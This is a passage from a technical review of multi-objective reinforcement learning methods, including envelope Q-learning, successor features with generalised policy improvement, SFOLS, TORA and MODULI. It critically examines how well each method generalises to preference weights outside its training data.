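The fruit tree is more informative because its size can vary. With 32 fruits, both neural methods are nearly perfect. With 128 fruits and the same 5,000 training episodes, the envelope agent's coverage ratio falls to 0.80 and the scalarised agent's to 0.68. Every path ends at a fruit that is best for some preference, so precision is always 1, and a ratio of 0.80 means that the agent found about two-thirds of the fruits. Yet its adaptation error is only about 0.03 (converted from the quality score that Yang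 and colleagues report), because with 128 fruits the second-best is usually almost as good as the best. The scalarised agent's error is about 0.08.

They also varied the number of weights paired with each recorded step. On the 64-fruit tree, raising this number from 1 to 128 cut the envelope agent's adaptation error from about 0.03 to 0.005, with no extra episodes. Denser coverage of the simplex during training therefore helps considerably, even when the test weights come from the same distribution as the training weights.

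The dialogue task is a telephone service for booking restaurants in Cambridge, with a simulated user and a 15% rate of speech-recognition errors. A successful dialogue earns 20 points on one objective, and each turn subtracts one point on the other. After 3,000 training dialogues, the envelope agent had an average utility of 2.65 over 5,000 test dialogues with random weights, and the scalarised agent had 2.38. An ordinary agent trained at a single setting, with a weight of 0.8 on brevity, reached 2.53. It ignored the user's weights, yet it beat the scalarised agent and trailed the envelope agent by only 0.12, which is less than the reported spread of about 0.22 on each figure. In principle the best fixed policy is the one for equal weights, but the agent trained there reached only 2.13, which suggests that 3,000 dialogues were not enough for it. The envelope agent's success rate rose as users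 put more weight on success, while the ordinary agents' rates stayed flat, which is better evidence that the envelope agent used its weights.

In Super Mario Bros., the agent sees screen images and has five objectives: moving right, saving time, staying alive, collecting coins and killing enemies. Over 500 test episodes with random weights, the envelope agent averaged 321 and the scalarised agent 163, with large spreads of 147 and 78. At equal weights the gap almost disappeared, at 320 against 302. It was widest at lopsided weights, such as half on coins and half on enemies, where the scores were 233 and 77. The envelope agent's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from following unusual weights better.

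### Working out the weights from a single score

Yang and colleagues also tested the agent in cases where the user doesn't state any weights. The agent receives only a single number as its reward and has to find the weights used to calculate it. The network stays frozen while a search procedure tries different weights as input and moves towards those that earn more reward.

On the fruit tree, the hidden reward was the amount of one nutrient. After 15 episodes, the search put a weight of 0.96 on protein when protein was the hidden objective, and 0.75 on vitamins or minerals when it was one of those. The Mario results are weaker. After 100 episodes, the largest weight was on the right objective in three games out of five, compared with none for the scalarised agent. In the other two games, the search put the most weight on staying alive when the hidden objective was time, and on coins when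 it was enemies. Yang and colleagues describe the inferred weights as concentrated on the right objectives, which overstates the result for these two games.

A search cannot be expected to recover the weights exactly. In the three-policy example, every weight above 2/3 leads to policy A and therefore to the same reward, so a search could not distinguish 0.7 from 1. This matters little if the user only wants the right behaviour. A better test would have measured how much reward the agent earned using the inferred weights, compared with the most it could have earned.

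### How new the test weights were

Yang and colleagues present these results as adaptation to unseen preferences, but they drew the training and test weights from the same distribution, a Gaussian cut off at zero and rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. This distribution covers the whole simplex, so a test weight is unseen only in the sense that those exact values were not drawn during training.

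With two objectives, the weights drawn for 3,000 training dialogues leave almost no gaps. Six objectives create a larger space to cover, but 5,000 episodes of six steps, with 32 new weight vectors per update, give almost a million draws. Coverage is sparse near the corners, where one objective has nearly all the weight. A uniform draw gives more than 0.9 of the weight to one of the six nutrients only about 6 times in 100,000. Test weights drawn from the same distribution hardly ever fall there either, so a failure near the corners would barely affect the average test result.

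The tests show that one network can hold dozens of policies and pick roughly the right one from the weights. The scalarised agent, given the same data, missed many of those policies. But training could draw weights from anywhere in the simplex, and the tree, the grid and the restaurant database were the same at test time, so the results don't show how the agent would behave outside its training range.

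### PD-MORL: aligning returns with weights

In *PD-MORL*, Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022) extended the approach to simulated robots with continuous actions. They were concerned that objectives often come in different units. Suppose one objective runs from 0 to 1, the other runs from 1 to 10, and the user's weights are (0.9, 0.1). An action worth (0.9, 1) scores 0.91 and one worth (0.1, 10) scores 1.09, so the agent chooses the second, which neglects the objective the user weighted more heavily.

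To fix this, they multiply the weighted score by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the return vector, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, the scores become about 0.68 and 0.13, so the first action wins.

This changes what the agent maximises and can make it prefer a worse return. With weights (1, 0), a return of (5, 0) keeps its score of 5, while (6, 8) drops from 6 to 3.6, so the agent would prefer (5, 0) even though (6, 8) is better on both objectives. Because good returns don't always point in the direction of the weights, Basaklar and colleagues fit an interpolator that first converts the weights into the direction where the matching solutions lie. Their convergence theorem must depend on some such alignment, because without it the update can settle on a dominated policy.

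The method also splits the simplex into regions and gives each its own worker process, so that every part gets enough data. That makes sense for training, but it removes the gaps that a test of generalisation would need. Chen and colleagues later found that PD-MORL does worse when it trains on only a few weights. Basaklar and colleagues report hypervolumes up to 25% larger than those of earlier methods on the robot tasks, with about a tenth of the parameters. PD-MORL needs a lot of computation, however. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) gives it fewer environment steps than PG-MORL, which trains a separate network for each solution, because running PD-MORL for as many was impractical.

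### Policies that behave alike under different weights

A weight-conditioned network can also learn to ignore the objective weights it is given. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) calls this mode collapse and proposes D³PO to prevent it. D³PO builds on PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the probability of an action.

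D³PO's first change is to apply the weights later. Suppose that, at equal weights, an action is better than average by 1 on one objective and worse by 0.9 on the other, giving a weighted total of 0.05. If the action's probability has already risen to PPO's limit, PPO discards this total and learns nothing from the step. D³PO applies the limit to each objective separately and then applies the weights. This removes the positive part, but the negative part, −0.45, still pushes the probability back down. Ambadkar and colleagues see this as recovering a lost signal. It is not obviously the right signal, because the update makes the action less likely even though it is slightly better than average overall for this user. The case for the change therefore depends on experiments.

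The second change is a penalty on policies that respond too little, or too much, to the weights. For each weight vector w, the program creates a close neighbour w′ and computes

(KL(π(w), π(w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²,

where KL measures how much the two action distributions differ and α sets how fast behaviour should change with the weights.

The front collapsed most clearly on a simulated humanoid that trades speed against energy. In a shortened training run, full D³PO reached a hypervolume of 376,000 and an expected utility of 511. Without the penalty, the front shrank to a single point, hypervolume fell to 232,000 and expected utility fell to 383. Setting α to 0, which rewards identical behaviour at neighbouring weights, also produced a single point. So did applying the weights early, even with the penalty. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.01 and 1 made little difference. On the hopper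 and a four-legged robot, however, removing the penalty reduced hypervolume by only 6% and 3% and did not collapse the front, so the problem may be confined to harder tasks.

Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that several rival methods collapsed on the humanoid as well, because their sparsity was 0. But the table gives those values to two decimals, in units of 10,000, so they may not be exactly zero. D³PO's own value of 0.003 would also round to 0.00. The plots are better evidence, because they show rival methods with only one or two points on the front for the humanoid and the four-legged robot. Even an agent with a one-point front may behave differently at different weights, though. If it earns (7, 7), (6, 5) and (3, 6) at three different weights, only the first is undominated, but the agent has still responded to the weights. Comparing its action distributions across weights in the same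 states would show whether it does.

Identical behaviour under different weights is sometimes correct. Ambadkar and colleagues define collapse as two different weight vectors in some region leading to the same actions in every state. By that definition the ideal agent for A, B and C has collapsed, because it rightly chooses C at both 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers expect the ordinary reward to outweigh the penalty in problems with only a few good policies, but their ablation on three robots doesn't test this.

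D³PO draws new weights from the whole simplex for every episode and holds none out for testing, so its claim to generalise to unseen preferences has the same basis as the 2019 claim for envelope Q-learning. A simple comparison of seen and unseen weights can also mislead, because a collapsed agent, which ignores its weights, would behave the same on both.

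## Reusing policies trained on other objectives: successor features and TORA

A weight-conditioned network maps a weight vector directly to behaviour, so at new weights it has to estimate both the value of each option and which one to take. Another approach stores several trained policies, along with the return each achieves on every objective. When a user gives new weights, the agent uses arithmetic to re-score the policies from those stored returns.

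### Scoring an old policy under new weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that share an environment but reward different things. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of measurable features of that step,

r(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′),

where φ might list, for example, which kinds of object the agent has just picked up. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

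ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

Because the weights are the same at every step, they can move outside the sum:

Q_w^π(s, a) = E[w · φ₁ + γ w · φ₂ + …] = w · ψ^π(s, a).

The value of an old policy under any new weights is therefore the dot product of its successor features and those weights. If the features are the rewards for the separate objectives, the successor features are the policy's expected return vector, as Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) point out in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*. If policies A and B have expected returns of (10, 1) and (1, 10), a user who puts a weight of w = 0.9 on the first objective and 0.1 on the second gets 9.1 from A and 1.9 from B. The agent can calculate both values without running either policy again.

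With exact totals, the agent can score an old policy equally well at weights far outside the training range, without extrapolating. It may still have no stored policy that performs well at those weights.

### Generalised policy improvement

The agent could pick the stored policy with the highest score and follow it to the end. Barreto and colleagues instead let it choose again at every state:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i w · ψ^{πᵢ}(s, a).

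In generalised policy improvement (GPI), the agent looks up the return from taking each available action and then following each stored policy. It keeps the highest return for each action, then takes the action with the highest return overall.

GPI can produce behaviour that no stored policy contains. Suppose the agent has stored A and B and comes to a junction with three exits. A takes the left exit, B takes the right, and the middle exit leads straight to the rewards of the compromise C = (7, 7). If the agent explored enough in training, it has an estimate of (7, 7) for the middle exit. At equal weights this scores 7, against 5.5 for the other exits, so the agent finds C without having trained for it.

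However, each estimate assumes that the agent makes one free choice and then follows an old policy. If C needs a second unusual turn after the middle exit, where both A and B would turn back and earn little, GPI gives the middle exit a low score and misses C.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the result is never worse than the best stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, then

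Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{πᵢ}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

With exact values the penalty disappears, and GPI can do strictly better than every stored policy when different policies are best in different states.

### What distance from the training weights costs

Being no worse than A and B is little comfort if both are bad for the user. A second theorem compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new weights. If the stored policies are optimal for training weights w₁, …, wₙ, then

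Q\*_w(s, a) − Q^π_w(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the length of the largest feature vector. The loss is small when the new weights lie close to some training weights and the estimates are accurate.

This is because moving the weights from wⱼ to w changes the reward for a single step by at most φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖, so it changes a policy's discounted total by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount. The change may raise the best attainable discounted total by this much and lower policy j's by as much, which gives the factor of 2. GPI does at least as well as policy j, so the bound also holds for GPI.

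This guarantee covers unseen weights, but it is loose. Suppose that γ = 0.99, rewards are never negative and no reward vector is longer than 1. At equal weights (w = 0.5), no policy can then score more than about 71. If the nearest training weight is w = 0.49, the bound on the loss is about 2.8. If it is w = 0.4, the bound is about 28, or 40% of the maximum score. For an agent trained on weights from 0 to 0.3 and tested at 0.9, the bound is about 170, which is more than any policy could score, so it is uninformative.

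An agent can do much better than the bound, as Barreto and colleagues found with a simulated two-joint arm. The arm had 12 possible targets, and the features were the negative distances to all of them. Each task put all the weight on one target, and the agent trained on only four tasks. The other eight tasks tested extrapolation, because their weight vectors were corners of the simplex that the agent had never trained on. Performance on these eight tasks still improved while the agent trained on the four. The physical closeness of some targets presumably helped the arm, but the bound cannot account for it because any two targets are √2 apart in weight space. The agent also recorded its distance to all 12 targets throughout training, so the eight held-out targets were new to it only as goals.

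Barreto and colleagues' other experiment is less direct evidence about unseen weights, because the agent kept learning. It moved through four rooms and collected objects of three kinds, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which itself earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Versions that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than the one with exact features. They suggest this is because the learned features gave a signal almost everywhere, while the exact ones were mostly zero.

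### Choosing the training weights by optimistic linear support

The distance bound does not determine which policies to store. Spreading training weights evenly over the simplex is wasteful, since a single policy may be best for a wide range of weights. SFOLS, which Alegre and colleagues introduced in 2022, picks the weights one at a time using an older method, optimistic linear support.

The score curve has kinks where the best stored policy changes. The weights at these kinks and at the ends of the range are the corner weights. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the stored score is a straight line and the best attainable score is convex, so the gap between them is also convex and is largest at one of the two corner weights. An agent can therefore find its worst shortfall by checking only the corner weights.

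To decide which corner weight to try next, SFOLS calculates the highest score there that earlier training runs have not ruled out. Its priority is the difference between this optimistic score and the best stored score. For A, B and C, the whole procedure takes five training runs:

| Run | Weight w | Best stored score | Highest score not ruled out | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | no limit yet | A, scoring 10 |
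| 2 | 0 | 1 | no limit yet | B, scoring 10 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 10 | C, scoring 7 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 7 | 8 | nothing above 7 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 7 | 8 | nothing above 7 |

After the first two runs, the stored lines for A and B cross at w = 1/2, where both policies score 5.5. The runs also showed that no policy scores more than 10 on either objective, so a policy scoring up to 10 might exist at equal weights. Training at w = 1/2 finds policy C.

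Adding C removes the kink at 1/2 and creates new ones at 1/3 and 2/3. The third run also showed that no policy's two returns add up to more than 14. At w = 1/3, the most favourable return vector still possible is (4, 10), which scores 8, one more than the best stored policy. Training at 1/3 and 2/3 finds nothing better than 7, so no corner weights remain and the algorithm stops. With a tolerance of 1, it could have stopped after the third run.

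The shortfall is now zero at every corner weight, so it is zero everywhere. The agent therefore has a provably optimal policy for w = 0.4, although it never trained at that weight. Alegre and colleagues proved the general result that GPI is optimal for every weight vector if the stored policies form a complete convex coverage set. Picking the best stored policy for each weight would then be optimal too, so GPI helps only while the set is incomplete. For that case, Alegre and colleagues bound the loss by the smaller of the stored set's worst shortfall and the distance bound from Barreto and colleagues.

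The proof covers only interpolation, because SFOLS starts at the corners of the simplex. SFOLS also takes much more computation as objectives are added, because the number of corner weights grows exponentially.

### How few policies SFOLS needs

Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS on Deep Sea Treasure over 30 seeds, using 64 weight vectors drawn uniformly from the simplex. The complete set contains ten policies, one for each treasure. With GPI, the agent was optimal at every weight from the third iteration on, although it had trained only three policies and lacked the other seven. When it had to follow a single stored policy to the end, it needed 13 iterations to obtain the complete set.

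They also compared SFOLS with choosing weights at random and with worst-case policy iteration, which always trains on the weights where the stored policies score lowest. Worst-case policy iteration stops too early because the lowest-scoring weights may just be hard. Once the agent has an optimal policy for them, the method learns nothing more, even if performance on other weights could still improve. In a grid version of the four-room task, worst-case policy iteration led for the first five iterations and then stalled while SFOLS kept improving.

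In a robot arm task with four targets, using neural networks instead of tables, SFOLS solved the task after five iterations. The other methods had not matched it after fifteen. Worst-case policy iteration had the higher hypervolume for the first six iterations, although SFOLS went on to obtain more reward across the test weights. Alegre and colleagues note that a set of varied but poor policies can have a high hypervolume.

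In another test on the arm, the weights changed every 10,000 steps without warning. The policies from SFOLS, combined by GPI with no further training, always matched or beat the alternatives. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent had to relearn after each change and had trouble adapting quickly enough.

### When training runs fall short: GPI-LS and GPI-PD

SFOLS assumes that each training run finds the best policy for its weight. Suppose the run at w = 1/2 is too short and ends with A again, scoring 5.5. SFOLS then has no corner weights left and stops with A and B, although C would have scored 7. The stored set falls short by 1.5, the same amount as the failed run.

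*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an algorithm called GPI-LS. A weight stays on the list until its training run meets a stopping criterion, so the agent can return to unfinished runs, and each new run starts from the best policy stored so far. GPI-LS also ranks corner weights by how much GPI already improves on the best stored policy at each one. At w = 1/2, with A and B stored, SFOLS optimistically estimates a gain of 4.5. GPI-LS would use 1.5 if the middle exit leads straight to C, and 0 if C takes two unusual turns. The GPI-LS figure is often too low, but it doesn't depend on earlier runs having been optimal. A low priority only delays a corner weight, so GPI-LS still finds a complete set eventually, provided that finished runs are optimal. If finished runs are within ε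 of optimal, so is the final set.

A companion method, GPI-PD, also learns a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and the reward vector, and trains partly on simulated steps. It concentrates on steps where switching to another stored policy would raise the estimated value most. GPI-PD keeps all its policies in one weight-conditioned network and chooses actions by

argmax_a max_{w′} w · Q(s, a, w′),

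where w′ ranges over the selected training weights. Envelope Q-learning searches over other weights in much the same way, but it does so when computing training targets, not when acting.

On Deep Sea Treasure, the agents had only 4,000 steps per iteration, compared with 100,000 in the 2022 experiments. SFOLS repeatedly stored suboptimal policies and settled on an incomplete set of policies. GPI-LS quickly brought the worst-case regret close to zero, and adding GPI-PD made it even faster. Envelope Q-learning always ended up worse, and its results varied a lot between runs, which Alegre and colleagues attribute to its randomly drawn training weights. They measured expected utility over 100 evenly spaced weights. The regret figures are reliable because the optimal policies for this task are known.

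In *Towards Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of his doctoral work, Alegre (2023) also reports results for Minecart and the simulated hopper. On the hopper, both methods ended with a higher expected utility than PG-MORL, even when PG-MORL had 9 million steps of experience, which he says is ten times as many as they had.

### Where the guarantee lapses

All these guarantees weaken when the stored values are approximate, as they are with any neural network. The penalty is 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error for any state, action and policy. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 20. With ten stored policies and the robot arm's nine actions, GPI takes the highest of 90 estimates at each step, so it tends to favour estimates that are too high. Storing more policies can therefore make the agent worse, and Alegre warns that a single error in one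 policy's estimates may ruin the combined policy.

New weights can also expose errors that did little harm in training. The dot product itself is exact, but it multiplies any error in an objective's estimated total by that objective's weight. If the agent overestimates the return on one objective by 2, its score is too high by 0.2 when that objective has a weight of 0.1, but by 1.8 when the weight is 0.9.

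Rewards outside the span of the features are another limit. If a robot's owner now cares about noise and no feature tracks noise, no choice of weights expresses the new reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee survives in such cases. The argument behind the distance bound indicates how much. If the true reward for each step differs by at most δ from the closest weighted sum of features, the bound on the loss grows by 2δ/(1 − γ). That is useful when the new reward nearly repeats the old ones, but not when it concerns something the agent never measured. (Forward-backward representations, a later method, learn features meant to cover rewards that nobody listed in advance.)

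The method fails in two ways when a request is not a weighted sum. An agent maximising its worse objective can still compare the totals of its stored policies and pick C, but it cannot use GPI to choose again at every state, because the right action now depends on the reward it has already collected. And if the compromise were (5, 5) instead of (7, 7), SFOLS would never store it, since no weight makes it the best choice.

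### TORA: one planner per objective

GPI chooses between stored policies, whereas *TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) blends planners trained separately on recorded trajectories, one for each objective. The system receives no blending weights until the user specifies them after training, so every mixture is new to it.

The planners are diffusion models, networks that start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible sequence of future states remains. Training and use proceed as follows:

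1. A reference planner learns from the whole dataset, without favouring any objective.
2. For each objective, the program samples pairs of trajectory segments and labels the one with the higher reward as preferred. It then fine-tunes a copy of the reference planner with direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training that makes preferred samples more likely without moving too far from the reference.
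3. At run time, all the planners look at the same noisy plan and predict the noise in it. The program adds up their predictions, multiplied by the user's weights, and uses the sum to clean the plan a little. It repeats this until the plan is finished.
4. A separate network works out which actions lead from each planned state to the next.

Adding predictions makes sense because of what each planner should have learned. Suppose that planner i seeks high returns Rᵢ but pays a penalty, scaled by β, for departing from the reference distribution p_ref. Its ideal distribution over trajectories τ is

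pᵢ(τ) ∝ p_ref(τ) exp(Rᵢ(τ)/β).

Raising each pᵢ to the power wᵢ and multiplying the results gives

p₁(τ)^{w₁} × … × pₘ(τ)^{wₘ} ∝ p_ref(τ) exp((w₁R₁(τ) + … + wₘRₘ(τ))/β),

because the weights sum to 1. This is the ideal distribution for the weighted objective. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, and a diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of a log-probability, so the predictions add up too.

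The three-policy example shows how this can produce a compromise that is unlikely under either planner alone. Suppose trajectories earning A, B and C are equally common in the data and β = 1. The planner for the first objective produces A about 95% of the time, the planner for the second produces B about 95% of the time, and each produces C about 5% of the time. At equal weights, their product gives C a probability of 69%, because C is the only outcome with a non-negligible probability under both planners. Multiplying distributions also avoids the problem with averaging actions around a pillar, since a plan that hits the pillar is unlikely under both planners.

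The formula holds for finished trajectories, but the method adds together predictions for noisy ones. Adding noise to a product of distributions doesn't give the product of the noisy distributions, so the combination is only approximate.

The preference labels are a more serious problem, because they record which segment earned more but not how much more. If C were (2, 2) instead of (7, 7), it would still rank between A and B on both objectives, so every comparison among the three would have the same label. But at equal weights, C is the best choice at (7, 7) and the worst at (2, 2). A weight of 0.5 in TORA may therefore not weight the actual returns equally.

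### What TORA's tests show

Li and colleagues trained TORA on D4MORL's expert data for four simulated robots, each with two objectives, and tested it at 501 weights. They compared its hypervolume with that of four methods they class as training without preference information. TORA did best on three robots, but its lead was clear only on the four-legged Ant, where it scored 6.21 million against 5.52 million for the best of the other methods. It scored 5.71 million against 5.59 million on HalfCheetah, with a spread of 0.19 million, and 5.16 million against 5.10 million on Walker2d. On Swimmer it was slightly behind, at 31,700 against 31,900.

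MODULI receives the weights during training. TORA's fronts were similar to MODULI's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but its hypervolume was lower on Ant. Li and colleagues suggest that MODULI benefited from training on weights close or identical to the test weights. But MODULI should have had the same advantage on the other robots, so this doesn't explain why the gap appeared on Ant.

Because hypervolume ignores the weights, it cannot settle whether the preference labels distort the trade-off. Expected utility, or return deviation, would test this directly.

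They also applied TORA to six safety tasks, with reward as one objective and low cost as the other. A normalised cost below 1 counts as safe. The strongest rival was OASIS, which conditions its diffusion model on reward and cost:

| Task | TORA: reward | TORA: cost | OASIS: reward | OASIS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
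| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Both methods keep average cost below the limit on every task. On DroneCircle, OASIS earns almost four times TORA's reward at a third of the cost, so a much better trade-off was possible than any TORA's mixtures reached.

TORA's safety figures also depend on how Li and colleagues chose the weights. They ran the agent at a range of weights and reported the safe setting with the highest reward. This shows that some mixture of the planners is safe, but not that a user could tell in advance which one. Finding it by trial means running the unsafe mixtures too, and so risking the failures the user wants to avoid.

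Li and colleagues say that users can add an objective by training one more planner and leaving the others unchanged. The design allows this, but the experiments don't test it, because they all had two objectives from the start. The new planner also needs data that includes the new reward. Li and colleagues expect difficulties with discrete actions, very random environments and noisy data. Some methods for language models also train one model per objective, but they average the models' parameters instead of their predictions.

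TORA never received the weights, but if MODULI was trained on trade-offs close to the test weights in this dataset, TORA learned from trajectories with the same trade-offs, without the labels. In the example, C was in the data, and the planners only had to keep it likely enough for the mixture to produce it. If C had been missing, p_ref would have given it almost no probability, and no choice of weights could have compensated. Testing whether TORA can compose a trade-off that isn't in the data would require removing the trajectories with that trade-off before training.

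## Withholding part of the preference range: the Shattered and Narrow datasets

To test their own planner, MODULI, Yuan and colleagues deleted the D4MORL trajectories with certain preference weights, trained agents on the rest and then tested them on the deleted weights. The Shattered dataset has gaps inside the weight range, so the agent has to interpolate. The Narrow dataset is missing both ends of the range, so the agent has to extrapolate.

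### What D4MORL contains

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, a benchmark for offline training. Five of its six tasks have two objectives each (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d), and Hopper-3obj has three. In HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, the agent trades speed against energy use, and in Hopper it trades running against jumping.

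The trajectories come from policies already trained with PG-MORL, roughly 70 for Ant and 2,445 for Hopper-3obj. For each trajectory, the program draws a weight vector, picks the policy whose weights are closest to it, runs that policy for up to 500 steps and stores the weights with the states, actions and rewards. The robot always takes the policy's action in the expert data, while in the amateur data the program randomly perturbs the action with a probability of 0.65. There are 1.8 million trajectories in total.

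D4MORL already included a mild test of coverage. Zhu and colleagues drew the weights in three ways, one uniform and two concentrated around the centre of the simplex, and expected the most concentrated set to be the hardest to learn from. But concentrating the weights thins the data towards the edges without leaving any region empty, so these datasets cannot test how an agent behaves where it has no data.

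They also excluded preference weights that the policies could not satisfy. For instance, Hopper cannot run without leaving the ground, so no trajectory has all its weight on running. As a result, the two-objective data contain neither corner of the simplex, and even an agent trained on the complete data must extrapolate when asked to pursue a single objective.

### Cutting gaps and trimming ends

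Yuan and colleagues start from a complete dataset and remove 30% of its trajectories:

1. They sort the trajectories by the weight on the first objective.
2. For the Shattered dataset, they pick three points at equal intervals in the sorted list and delete the same number of trajectories around each point.
3. For the Narrow dataset, they delete 15% of the trajectories from each end of the list.

With 50,000 trajectories, this removes 5,000 around each of the three points, or 7,500 from each end.

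The weights removed this way are close to weights that remain. In their 2026 paper on FP2, Yang and colleagues list the range of weights in each robot's data. If the weights fill that range evenly, each gap in Shattered covers 10% of it, and no missing weight is more than 5% of the range from the remaining data. In Narrow, a missing weight can be up to 15% of the range away.

| Robot | Weight on the first objective in the complete data | Largest distance to remaining data, Shattered | Largest distance to remaining data, Narrow |
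|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.077 to 0.905 | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| Walker2d | 0.167 to 0.742 | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| Ant | 0.239 to 0.702 | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.167 to 0.623 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Hopper | 0.321 to 0.565 | 0.012 | 0.037 |

Narrow's missing weights lie outside the training range and are up to three times farther from the data than Shattered's, so a worse result on Narrow could come from either difference. Comparing extrapolation with interpolation at equal distance would require gaps three times as wide, such as one central gap containing all of the withheld 30%.

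Deleting a range of weights also doesn't always delete the behaviour that suits them. With the policies A = (10, 1), B = (1, 10) and C = (7, 7), removing every trajectory with a weight between 0.4 and 0.5 leaves plenty of examples of C, because C is also the best policy at 0.6. The agent only has to keep choosing C across the gap. The robots have many more policies, so the gaps in their data remove some behaviours, but similar ones remain on either side.

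On Hopper-3obj, preferences are sorted by the first weight alone, so withholding part of the list removes strips from the triangle of possible weights. The Narrow version removes the extremes of the first weight, but extremes of the other two can remain because they can fall in the middle of the sorted list. It is therefore a less complete test of extrapolation than its name suggests.

### The older methods

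Yuan and colleagues compared MODULI with methods that Zhu and colleagues had adapted from single-objective offline learning. The suffix (P) marks versions that receive the preference weights as an input.

BC(P) uses behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded action for a given state and weights. It copies poor trajectories as faithfully as good ones.

MORvS(P) also takes a target return as input. In training, the target is the return that the recorded trajectory went on to achieve, so the network learns which actions lead to which returns. At test time, it needs a target that suits the user's weights, so Zhu and colleagues learn a mapping from weights to attainable returns. The maximum on every objective, which is (10, 10) in the three-policy example, doesn't work as a target because no trajectory achieved it. MODT(P) uses similar inputs but feeds them to a transformer, which also receives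 the recent history of states, actions and returns.

At a weight missing from the training data, MORvS(P) and MODT(P) must interpolate or extrapolate twice. The mapping has to produce a sensible target return, and the network has to act well for a combination of weights and returns that was also absent from the training data.

### How MODULI plans

Like TORA, MODULI plans future states by diffusion and uses a separate network to produce the actions. However, it has a single planner, which takes the weights and a target return as inputs and replans from the new state after each action. Plans cover 32 states for Hopper and Walker2d and four for the other robots.

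MODULI avoids the unattainable target by rescaling returns separately for each weight. For each trajectory, the program finds all the trajectories whose weights lie within a small distance ε, which is 0.001 for two objectives and 0.003 for three. It then rescales the return gᵢ on each objective:

g̃ᵢ = (gᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum come from those neighbours. Suppose that the data near w = 0.5 contain C = (7, 7) and a clumsy run worth (5, 5), and the data near w = 0.9 contain A = (10, 1) and a clumsy run worth (8, 0). C and A both become (1, 1), and the clumsy runs both become (0, 0). At test time, MODULI always asks for (1, 1), which means the best that anyone achieved near the requested weights.

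The cruder scaling mentioned earlier uses the range of returns in the whole dataset. Using it reduced hypervolume on the complete expert data for Walker2d from 5.20 million to 2.70 million. The neighbourhood method can still produce an impossible target near weights where the best policy changes. Near w = 1/3, the neighbours would include both B = (1, 10) and C = (7, 7), so a target of (1, 1) would mean returns of (7, 10), which neither policy earns.

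A missing weight has no neighbours in the data, but MODULI doesn't need any at test time because the target is always (1, 1). The network has to infer what good performance is at that weight.

### The slider

Yuan and colleagues found that when a weight is missing from the data, the planner alone tends to produce the plan for the nearest weight that is present. They therefore trained a second network, the slider, to predict how plans change as the weight changes.

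The diffusion model stays frozen while the slider learns. Write ε(x, w) for the noise that the diffusion model predicts in a partly noisy plan x at weight w. The slider learns to output

[ε(x, w + δ) − ε(x, w − δ)] / 2δ,

where δ is at most 0.001. This is a numerical estimate of the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weight. On Swimmer, for example, the robot's movements get larger as the weight moves from energy to speed, and the slider should capture that trend.

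Suppose the Hopper data end at w = 0.53 and a user asks for 0.56. MODULI starts from 0.53, the nearest weight in the data, and shifts the plan gradually towards 0.56 over ten denoising steps. Each step raises the weight input by 0.003, a tenth of the gap, and adds 0.003 times the slider's output to the predicted noise.

This is linear extrapolation, which works if behaviour keeps changing in the same direction at roughly the same rate, but cannot predict a switch. An agent trained on A, B and C with weights from 0 to 0.3 would encounter only B, so the derivative would be zero and the slider would keep producing B at 0.9, where A is best. The method is better suited to the robots because their fronts are much smoother and the distances are short. Even so, Yuan and colleagues report that the slider tended to diverge quickly at missing weights with ReLU, a common activation function, and was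 more stable with another, Mish.

The MODULI paper tests its method with and without the slider on nine Narrow datasets. In most of them, the slider raised hypervolume and brought the returns at missing weights closer to the experts'. A second comparison suggests that the slider matters most beyond the ends of the preference range. It uses a variant without the slider, in which a separate classifier steers plans towards high returns. In the gaps of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer, this variant comes about as close to the experts' returns as MODULI. Beyond the ends of the range, its average deviation from those returns is about three times MODULI's on Ant and HalfCheetah and eleven times on Swimmer. The variant also differs in how it uses returns, so the slider may not account for the whole difference.

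### Gaps do little harm, and missing ends do more

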